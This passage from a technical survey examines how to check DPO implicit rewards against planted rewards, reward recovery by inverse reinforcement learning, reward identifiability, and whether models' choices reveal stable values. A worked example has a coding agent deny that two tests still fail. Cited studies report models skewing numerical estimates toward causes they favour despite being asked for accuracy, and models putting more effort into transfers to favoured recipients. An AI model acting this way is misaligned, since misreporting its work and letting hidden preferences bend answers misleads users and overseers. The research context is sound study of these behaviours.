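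The researchers trained policies with DPO, PPO and several other methods, in 22 runs with different settings. Every 100 steps, they measured each policy's average reward under the classifier and its divergence from the reference model. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at the same divergence, even when PPO could use the classifier's scores directly.

This experiment compared only policies. Rafailov and colleagues do not report how often DPO's implicit reward ranked two continuations in the same order as the classifier, although they had both models and the classifier's scores.

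A high average reward does not guarantee the right order. Suppose training moves the probabilities of A, B, C and D from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.12, 0.06, 0.02 and 0.80. The average true reward rises from 1 to 2.5, but the implicit reward gives the order D, A, B, C, which gets three of the six pairs wrong. A policy is guaranteed to rank everything correctly only if it has the highest possible reward for its divergence, because it is then the exact optimum for some beta. The policy in this example has a divergence of 1.38, and its reward is close to 2.68, the highest possible at that divergence. DPO's advantage over PPO therefore makes a correct ranking more plausible, but it does not measure whether the ranking is correct.

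A direct comparison also could have tested only the order of the continuations, because the classifier's one-sided labels didn't show how large the gaps were.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) includes the kind of comparison that the sentiment experiment lacks, though without a planted reward. It correlates the implicit reward margins of several DPO variants, trained from Llama 3.2 3B, with differences in UltraFeedback scores. Two variants had similar Spearman correlations, but one had a much lower Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits. That variant ranked the preferences by strength about as well as the other but got their relative sizes wrong. A planted-reward test should report both correlations if anyone plans to use the margins to measure preference strength.

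### Ten planted words in Gemma

Christian and colleagues used a planted preference to choose the weighted score from the opening section. This score keeps tokens that neither model would produce from dominating the implicit reward between two models.

The researchers took ten words from the authority category of a dictionary of moral language, including "respect", "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". They paired each word with 36 prompts, such as requests to name the best thing in the world in one word, and fine-tuned a copy of Gemma 2 2B on the resulting 360 examples. The fine-tuned model answered each of nine held-out prompts with one of the ten words, which confirmed that it had learned the preference.

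The ten words were planted by supervised fine-tuning, not preference training. According to *Beyond Imitation* (2025), the two methods differ less than they seem to, because under standard assumptions supervised fine-tuning on tokens is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. A fine-tuned model therefore also implies a reward for each token. A more important limit is that the ten words were not ranked, so the test could show whether a score finds favoured words but not whether it orders them correctly.

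The score that Christian and colleagues settled on multiplies the log-ratio by the average of the token's two probabilities, $p_1$ in the first model and $p_2$ in the second:

$$s = \frac{p_1+p_2}{2}\,\log\frac{p_2}{p_1}.$$

They call it the mixture-weighted log-ratio. Three made-up tokens show its effect.

| Probability in the first model | Probability in the second model | Raw log-ratio | Mixture-weighted score |
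|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.013 |
| $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-12}$ | −6.91 | $-3.5 \times 10^{-9}$ |

The token in the last row has by far the largest absolute raw score, although no reader would notice the change. Weighting reduces its score to almost zero.

Weighting also reverses the order of the other two tokens, putting the one that rose from 0.001 to 0.01 below the one that rose from 0.2 to 0.4. If the second model were the exact optimum for some reward, the token that rose to 0.01 would have the higher reward, as the raw log-ratio indicates. The weighted score measures which changes matter most to the model's output, so it suits a search for words that distinguish two models. A check against a known ranking should use the raw log-ratio, especially for whole responses, whose probabilities are often so small that every weighted score would be close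 to zero.

Christian and colleagues compared eight scores by counting how many of the ten planted words each placed in its top ten. With the chat template used in training, four found all ten: the mixture-weighted score, a score weighted by $p_2$ alone, a log-ratio with log-probabilities capped at −10, and a score based on another measure of divergence. Without that template, the mixture-weighted and $p_2$-weighted scores did equally well. The main text describes the mixture-weighted score as the best of those tested, but the detailed results show this tie.

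They chose the mixture-weighted score because swapping the two models exactly reverses its ranking. The $p_2$-weighted score doesn't have this symmetry, and it can miss words whose probability has collapsed. If a token falls from 0.4 to $10^{-9}$, its mixture-weighted score is −3.96, but its $p_2$-weighted score is only $-2 \times 10^{-8}$. The planted words all gained probability, so the test didn't directly examine losses. By symmetry, though, the mixture-weighted score would rank the same words at the bottom if the two models were swapped.

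The score was also specific to the planted change. Of the dictionary's ten categories, only the one that supplied the words had a non-zero average score.

Christian and colleagues used this score to compare seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 models with three Gemma 2 models on the "greatest thing ever" prompt. A higher score means that the Llama model favours the word more. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs of models. "Love" was among the bottom two tokens every time, and "Freedom" was among the highest in 17 pairs. The gap between the two words grew with the size of the Gemma model and, with one exception, the size of the Llama model.

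The 21 comparisons are not independent, because they reuse ten models and one prompt. Nobody planted this difference either, so there is no true answer to compare it with. But results from explicit reward models give some independent support. On 27 prompts asking for the best or greatest thing, reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships lower.

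### Learning a separate reward from samples

Computing the log-ratio requires token probabilities from both models, but many commercial systems return only text. Inverse reinforcement learning can work from samples alone by training a new network to score the model's typical behaviour above some alternative.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this on toxicity. They used reinforcement learning to make two small Pythia models less toxic, with a toxicity classifier as the true reward. They paired non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the original, and trained a linear layer on the original model's hidden representations to score the non-toxic ones higher. The recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84 per cent accuracy for the 70-million-parameter model and 89 per cent for the 410-million-parameter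 one.

Sorting the outputs by toxicity already reveals much of the planted reward, so this was not a blind recovery. The policy's behaviour still seemed to matter, since accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50 per cent when its toxicity training had gone badly. The recovered rewards were slightly more accurate on the toxicity labels than the classifier that had served as the true reward, so they must have disagreed with it on some sentences. Accuracy on these labels is therefore not the same as agreement with the planted reward.

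Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on the recovered rewards. These figures give the probability of toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of test prompts.

| Model | Before toxicity training | Trained on true reward | Trained on recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The smaller model gives the better evidence. The true reward hardly changed the larger model's behaviour, so any reward with little effect would have produced a similar result.

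Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, avoided sorting the outputs. For each prompt, they took one response from an aligned model $\pi_E$ and four from its baseline $\pi_0$, and trained a network to identify the aligned model's response. If the candidates are $y_0, \dots, y_4$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that $y_i$ came from the aligned model as

$$P(i) = \frac{\pi_E(y_i \mid x)/\pi_0(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_{j=0}^{4} \pi_E(y_j \mid x)/\pi_0(y_j \mid x)}.$$

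The network's scores pass through a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The scores fit best when each equals the log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The network therefore estimates, from text alone, the same quantity that an implicit reward computes from probabilities.

Beigi and colleagues planted five existing reward models, one at a time, with Llama 2 7B as the baseline. Their introduction gives a correlation of at least 0.89 between the recovered and true rewards in every case, but the results show Spearman correlations from 0.81 to 0.89. Pairwise accuracy ran from 84 to 88 per cent. The top tenths of responses under the recovered and true rewards overlapped by 89 to 93 per cent, which matters because reinforcement learning pushes a policy towards high-scoring responses. For one reward model, increasing the data from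 5,000 to 50,000 pairs raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89, and adding more brought almost no improvement.

They then trained fresh policies from the baseline on the recovered rewards and compared them with policies trained to copy the aligned model in two other ways. These were supervised fine-tuning on its outputs, and DPO with its responses as chosen and the baseline's as rejected. In the table, the share of the gain is the rise in true reward over the baseline, divided by the aligned model's rise. The win rates are against the aligned model, with GPT-4 as judge, so 50 per cent means no overall preference.

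| Policy | Average true reward | Share of the gain | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.15 | 0% | 18.2% |
| Supervised copy | 3.78 | 68% | 38.5% |
| Trained on recovered reward | 4.41 | 94% | 48.1% |
| DPO copy | 4.52 | 99% | 49.6% |
| Aligned model | 4.55 | 100% | 50.0% |

Beigi and colleagues write that the recovered rewards reproduce 96 to 99 per cent of the alignment gain, but these averages give 94 per cent. That is still a strong result, but it should be judged against the supervised copy, which achieved 68 per cent of the gain by imitation, without recovering any reward. The DPO copy came closest to the aligned model. Comparing its implicit reward with the planted one would have tested the log-ratio directly, but Beigi and colleagues report no such comparison.

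A separately trained reward model can also inherit preferences from its base model. When Christian and colleagues trained explicit reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data, the two still had different word preferences after 77,000 pairs. Removing the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Repeating the recovery with a second base model helps reveal these inherited preferences. Beigi and colleagues used three base models and found a correlation of 0.88 or 0.89 with the planted reward for each, though models with equal correlations can still have different errors.

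### Scoring the retrained model

Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, turn the retraining step into a single number called Model-Fit. If $R^*(\pi)$ is a policy's average true reward, then

$$\text{Model-Fit} = \frac{R^*(\pi_{\text{recovered}})}{R^*(\pi_{\text{true}})},$$

where the first policy learned from the recovered reward and the second from the true one. This team is separate from the two Chen-led teams mentioned earlier.

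The method describes a reward as a weighted list of goals in plain language, such as being concise. A language model reads responses from successive training checkpoints and proposes goals. Other models score responses on each goal, and the method keeps the goals that best explain the reward. In the controlled tests, the true reward was a weighted sum of three such goals. Model-Fit consistently exceeded 90 per cent across two base models and two reinforcement learning algorithms, and also with several existing reward models.

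However, the method fits its goals to the true reward's scores, which violates the third step of the design. The result shows that a short list of goals can substitute for a known reward, but not that the list could be found from the policy alone.

Model-Fit also includes reward that the model earned before training. With Beigi and colleagues' averages, the untrained baseline would score 47 per cent and the supervised copy 83 per cent, and a Model-Fit of 90 per cent would correspond to 81 per cent of the gain. Adding a constant to every reward also changes the ratio, although it doesn't affect what a policy learns. Adding 10, for example, would raise the baseline's Model-Fit to 84 per cent. The share of the gain avoids both problems, and Wen and colleagues' ratio of gains, described earlier, has the same form.

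People may not find two policies alike even when Model-Fit is high. Chen and colleagues showed people a response from the original aligned model and asked which of four others behaved most like it. People picked the model trained on the recovered goals 36 per cent of the time and the unaligned base model 21 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent. The model trained on the recovered goals did better than the alternatives, but the margin is modest for a method with a Model-Fit above 90 per cent.

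Retraining can also fail when the recovered reward is right. *GRACE* (2025) uses a language model to write reward functions for simulated tasks. It recovered rewards with high accuracy, but new policies trained on some of them failed to learn because the rewards gave too little guidance along the way. Adding intermediate rewards made the signal denser. Researchers should therefore retry a failed run with a different training set-up before rejecting the recovered ranking.

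### Looking for planted preferences in activations

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) planted preferences with DPO and looked for them in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. They trained 50 versions of Qwen3 8B, each to pick one particular word, such as "accordion", from a short list. On lists with new alternatives, the models chose their preferred word 88 per cent of the time, up from 27 per cent before training.

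The researchers had already found a direction in the activations that they call the value axis, where "value" means expected success at a task, not moral worth. To find it, they used simulated conversations in which a model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule and receives +1 or −1 for each attempt. The axis is the average difference between the activations just after and just before the words that satisfy the rule.

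The preferred word had the highest value on this axis in 21 per cent of lists before DPO and 36 per cent afterwards, and the share rose in 44 of the 50 models. If the axis fully captured the planted preference, the preferred word should have ranked highest on nearly every list. The preference also carried over to ordinary sentences, where values rose about 24 times as much for preferred words as for control words. The axis therefore detects the planted preference on average but does not reliably predict which word a model will choose.

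Part of the reason may be that the axis tracks the model's confidence in its own response rather than how desirable an option is. When Jiang and colleagues measured the words in the user's prompt instead of the model's answer, DPO made almost no difference. The planted preferences also had side effects. When asked to use their preferred words as names in programming problems, the models wrote shorter code with fewer comments.

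These 50 models would suit a direct test of the implicit reward, since each has a known favourite word and the original Qwen model can serve as the reference. The planted reward ranks the favourite above all other words, which are tied, so the test should count only pairs that include the favourite. Jiang and colleagues don't report the log-ratios, which would show whether the implicit reward identifies the favourite more reliably than the value axis does.

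## Judging what agreement shows about behaviour and values

Agreement with a known ranking can prompt four different claims about a policy, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The implicit reward fits these pairs | Accuracy on the pairs, computed with the right reference model and compared with simple scorers such as length |
| The implicit reward ranks new responses correctly | Accuracy on new prompts, reworded responses and kinds of comparison that were rare in training |
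| The policy behaves accordingly when it generates | Samples from the policy and from the reference model, judged by the known ranking |
| The policy holds a value that guides it across situations | Choices and actions in several different kinds of task, including some that don't mention the value, with the reference model run on the same tasks |

The tests described so far concern fit and new responses. Claims about behaviour and values need different experiments.

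### From ranking to behaviour

Accuracy is a weak indicator of output quality even when training works perfectly. In the four-response example, the exact optimum ranks all six pairs correctly by implicit reward for any beta, but how often its answers beat the reference model's depends heavily on beta. These win rates assume Bradley–Terry annotators.

| Policy | Implicit-reward accuracy | Win rate against the reference |
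|---|---|---|
| Optimum at beta 20 | 100% | 51% |
| Optimum at beta 2 | 100% | 60% |
| Optimum at beta 0.5 | 100% | 79% |

Accuracy depends only on which response in each pair became more likely relative to the other. The win rate also depends on the size of that change and on how the probabilities of responses outside the pairs changed. The policy described earlier that was trained only to prefer D over C ranks that pair correctly, but it mostly answers A or B, and its answers beat the reference model's only 42 per cent of the time.

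In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for a connection between accuracy and quality in real models. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven betas with each of three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC's hinge loss). They evaluated each policy after one pass through the data and at four earlier checkpoints. GPT-4 judged whether the policy's summaries were better than the ones in the dataset.

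Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference model. When beta was small enough to allow large moves, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the data. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost at once, while the largest model's showed little or no decline with IPO. The win rates closely fit the curve $d(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the divergence and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Earlier work had found the same curve for policies trained against an explicit reward model. Dropping the explicit model therefore doesn't prevent over-optimisation, in which quality falls while the training objective continues to improve.

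For DPO and SLiC, implicit-reward accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but model size explained all of it, because larger models ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among models of the same size, accuracy had no discernible relation to win rate. Training loss didn't predict win rate any better. Comparing models of different sizes can therefore wrongly suggest that accuracy is useful for choosing between checkpoints of a single model. However, the accuracy results come from one summarisation task and one model family, and a narrow spread of accuracies would weaken any correlation.

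Length was part of the problem. When Rafailov and colleagues regressed the log-ratios of the policies' own samples on sample length, length explained more of the variation for weaker models and for policies that had stayed closer to the reference. But training the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a length correction did not stop its decline.

The researchers attribute the decline to how little the loss constrains the policy. Suppose a prompt has three responses, the reference model gives the first two equal probability, and annotators split evenly between those two. The third response does not appear in the data. The DPO loss is lowest whenever the first two remain equally likely, so a policy that gives them 50 per cent each has the same loss as one that gives them 1 per cent each and the third 98 per cent. The researchers also trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between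 two sequences. With all three losses, substantial probability moved to sequences outside the data.

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) supports a more general argument against judging a policy by its accuracy on fixed pairs. Zhang and Ranganath set two conditions for evaluating a generative model from preference data. The score should rise with the chance that annotators prefer the model's output, and it should weight each output by how often the model produces it. They prove that only a win rate meets both, either plain or with an increasing function applied to each preference probability. Accuracy on fixed pairs fails the second condition because the policy may almost never write the responses in those pairs.

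Other experiments mostly gave similar results. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used IPO to train some policies on fixed pairs and others on fresh samples from the policy itself. Across four datasets, the policies trained on fixed pairs were better at telling good responses from bad ones but wrote worse responses. The two abilities were only weakly correlated, within and across experiments. Chen and colleagues similarly found that likelihood accuracy stopped tracking the win rate once a policy had moved far from its reference. In the Hamiltonian-cycle test, a policy ranked 99 per cent of pairs correctly but produced no correct cycles.

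*Ultra-DPO*, the November 2026 study in which held-out accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, also includes a reinforcement learning run with an explicit reward model, where the reward score and the win rate rose together over the whole range tested. This apparent exception doesn't support using accuracy on fixed pairs, because the reward score is an average over the policy's own samples. Zhang and Ranganath similarly report that, across methods that optimise the win rate directly, a lower training loss tended to go with a higher win rate.

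Behaviour can also improve when the implicit reward ranks poorly. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) studied image generators trained on human preferences. Existing methods produced images that reward models scored highly, but their implicit rewards were close to chance at picking the preferred image in a pair. The paper's own method exceeded 60 per cent accuracy. Diffusion models don't supply exact probabilities, so approximation error may explain some of the poor accuracy. Still, a failed ranking check is weak evidence that a policy's output hasn't improved.

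The log-ratio of the chosen response may be a better guide in some tasks. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compared 16 DPO configurations for an agent that calls software tools. A positive log-ratio for the correct response was more useful for choosing a checkpoint than the margin or accuracy. In the summarisation experiments, however, win rates at first rose as the chosen responses' average log-ratio became more negative. The results may differ because a tool call often has only one correct form, so a policy that becomes less likely to produce it has probably become worse at the task. A policy that becomes less likely to produce a particular summary may instead assign more probability to other good summaries.

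A test of behaviour should sample answers from both the policy and the reference model on new prompts, since the policy may write good answers only because the reference model already did.

### Preferences that cancel

An implicit reward measures how the trained model differs from the reference model, so it leaves out any preference the two share. Suppose a user asks a coding agent whether its work is finished when two tests still fail. The agent can admit the failures or deny them.

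| | Admits the failures | Denies them |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Policy probability | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Implicit reward at a beta of 1 | −0.05 | 0.69 |

The implicit reward ranks denial first because training lowered the probability of admitting the failures from 0.95 to 0.9. Training made the agent less honest, but it is still mostly honest. If training had left the probabilities of admission and denial at 0.95 and 0.05, both implicit rewards would be zero and the check would record a tie, even though the policy would admit the failures 95% of the time.

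The same cancellation would hide a bad preference that the reference model acquired in pretraining. An audit should therefore report what the reference and the policy each do on the test prompts, as well as the log-ratio. Comparing two different models has the same limit. The Gemma–Llama comparison shows which words one model favours more than the other, but a word that both favour strongly can score near zero.

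If the reference is unknown, the policy doesn't show how much of a preference comes from the reward. The objective from the derivation of DPO can be rewritten as

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] + \beta H(\pi),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The reward and the reference appear only as a sum, so different combinations can produce the same policy. Each of these combinations gives exactly the policy in the coding example:

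| Reference probability of admitting | Reward for admitting minus reward for denying |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.20 |
| 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.95 | −0.75 |

More samples from the policy would not identify the reference policy, so someone has to know it or assume one. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recover rewards from demonstrations of tasks such as robot control. Their method subtracts the reference policy's contribution, and they suggest a simple reference such as a uniform distribution over actions. With a language model, a uniform reference would make grammar look like the main thing training rewarded, because random strings of tokens are almost never grammatical.

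*Partial identifiability and misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, a thesis on inferring rewards from behaviour, uses the term "behavioural model" for the assumed link between a reward and the policy it produces. The assumed reference is part of this model. According to the thesis, the true link between human preferences and behaviour is too complex for a simple model to capture fully. An error in the assumed link leads to an error in the recovered reward, however much behaviour one observes.

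### Rewards that give the same policy

Even with a known reference, many rewards can produce the same policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which ones in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat behaviour as a series of actions, each leading from one state to another. One of the policies they study maximises reward plus an entropy term, as in the formula above. They prove that this policy determines the reward except for two kinds of change, called potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

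Potential shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state, with zero for final states, and changes the reward of a step from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $a$ is the action and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and $\gamma$ is usually 1. Suppose a two-token response earns 0 for its first token and 3 for its second. Setting $\Phi$ to 2 after the first token, and to zero elsewhere, changes these rewards to 2 and 1. The total is still 3, so the policy doesn't change, but now the first token appears to be the more valuable one. A non-zero $\Phi$ for the prompt itself plays the role of the prompt-only term $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the derivation of DPO.

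S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so S′-redistribution can't change the reward of any text the model can write. It matters for agents, whose commands can succeed or fail. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward can fit an agent's behaviour perfectly in one environment and still assign any average value, in a new environment, to actions whose results differ there. Without further assumptions, a reward recovered in one environment therefore doesn't establish what the agent will pursue in another.

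Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how people use the reward. Skalse and colleagues call it unproblematic if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended application. Ranking complete responses to one prompt meets this condition, but ranking single tokens or responses to different prompts does not. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems* offers a way to measure how much performance an application could lose if a method picks the wrong reward among those that fit the data.

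*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that the difference in value, meaning expected total reward, between two policies can be identified even when the reward can't. The paper studies an agent that maximises reward plus entropy, and uses the logarithm of the agent's action probabilities in place of the unknown reward. This changes every policy's value by the same amount, so the difference between any two policies stays correct.

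This cancellation occurs in the four-response example, where every implicit reward is 1.27 below the true one. The optimal policy's average reward is 0.28 instead of 1.55, and the reference policy's is −0.27 instead of 1, so the difference is 0.55 either way. Over many steps, the result of van der Laan and colleagues holds only if the discount factor and the effects of actions stay the same. To identify the reward itself, they add a convention, such as setting the reward of one particular action to zero in every state.

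Their result does not solve the problem of an unknown reference model. The agent they study has no separate reference model, so for a language model their substitute would measure the reward plus $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the coding example, always admitting the failures would score 2.20 higher than always denying them, which correctly describes the policy's overall tendency. But if the reference probability of admitting was 0.95, preference training rewarded denial over admission by 0.75.

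### From choices to values

Since an implicit reward leaves out inherited preferences, researchers who want to know what a model values usually watch what it chooses. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case that models have stable preferences. They gave 20 models pairs of tasks and had each model pick one task from each pair and start work on it. The models therefore faced a consequence of their choice, unlike in studies where models only state which of two outcomes they would prefer.

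The preferences were often strong and shared across models. Models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer the user would probably not welcome. On average, this lowered a question's rating by 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, so a model would choose it over an otherwise comparable question only about one time in seven. More capable models also had fewer circular preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

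These are good reasons to treat the choices as more than noise. But models agreed less on professional tasks, with correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, than on questions, where the median was 0.79. One of the clearest preferences may also reflect familiarity. Nearly every model most liked a set of questions that the researchers had built from what models write when free to write anything, so those questions call for text that models already tend to produce. Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose, which covers this case but is weaker than a value that guides behaviour elsewhere.

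In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the preferences models show in their choices also affect their effort. They asked seven models to choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings predicted held-out choices with 94 per cent accuracy. The models were then asked to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged best. Some prompts offered an outcome the model had ranked high, and others offered one it had ranked low.

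The offers made no reliable difference. Judges who couldn't see the offers preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 48.7 to 53.6), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a significant benefit. The models could have done better work, because urging them to try harder improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations, and the work they then produced won 76.8 per cent of comparisons overall.

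Many of the low-ranked outcomes also saved lives, so the difference in incentive between high- and low-ranked outcomes may have been small. But high-ranked outcomes also didn't produce better work than offering no outcome at all. The models did respond when success would fund something harmful, and their work then won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work done without that condition. The preferences measured in the choice test therefore did not act as incentives in these tasks, but the result doesn't show that consequences never matter to a model.

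*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found preferences that affect other tasks. Models were asked to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models shifted their estimates towards the good cause, even though the prompt asked for accuracy. In another test, models gave their opinions of leisure activities and then, in a separate conversation, were asked to pick between activities at random for a user. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had rated higher. In an exploratory test, models worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

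Preferences therefore carry over to some tasks and not others. The biases in *Value Leakage* were often small, and Betley and colleagues don't claim that models pursue these values beyond the situations tested. The results may differ because Zhou and Ackerman changed what success would pay for, while the giraffe question let the model bring about the good outcome by changing its answer. A claim that a model holds a value should name the situations where someone has observed the value's effects and any where it had no effect.

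These studies measure choices, answers and effort, but not log-ratios. They can't confirm or refute an implicit-reward ranking, because a model's choices reflect both the effects of preference training and tendencies the reference model already had. Researchers could give a DPO-trained policy and its reference model the same choices and unrelated tasks, then test whether the implicit reward predicts the differences in their behaviour.

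### Wording the result

Suppose developers train a policy to admit uncertainty instead of guessing. These example wordings use made-up figures and run from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| What the evidence supports | Wording |
|---|---|
| Fit to these pairs | "With the supervised checkpoint as reference, the implicit reward ranked the candid response higher in 88 per cent of 1,000 training pairs." |
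| Ranking of new responses | "On 1,000 pairs from new prompts, the implicit reward agreed with the known ranking 78 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval: 75 to 81). Agreement was 74 per cent on paraphrases. A length-only scorer reached 56 per cent." |
| Changed behaviour | "On 500 new questions with no known answer, the policy admitted uncertainty 62 per cent of the time. Its reference model did so 35 per cent of the time." |
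| A value with effects in several situations | "The policy also admitted uncertainty more often than its reference when summarising documents, reporting on its own code and advising users who wanted a firm answer. It did not do so when guessing was the only way to finish a task." |

The claim "the model values candour" is stronger than any of these because it isn't limited to particular situations. The exception in the last row would count against it.

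If the implicit reward orders only 52 per cent of 1,000 new pairs correctly, that is evidence that preference training did not reliably shift those responses in the known order. We can't conclude from this that the policy prefers to guess, because the reference model may already have been candid.
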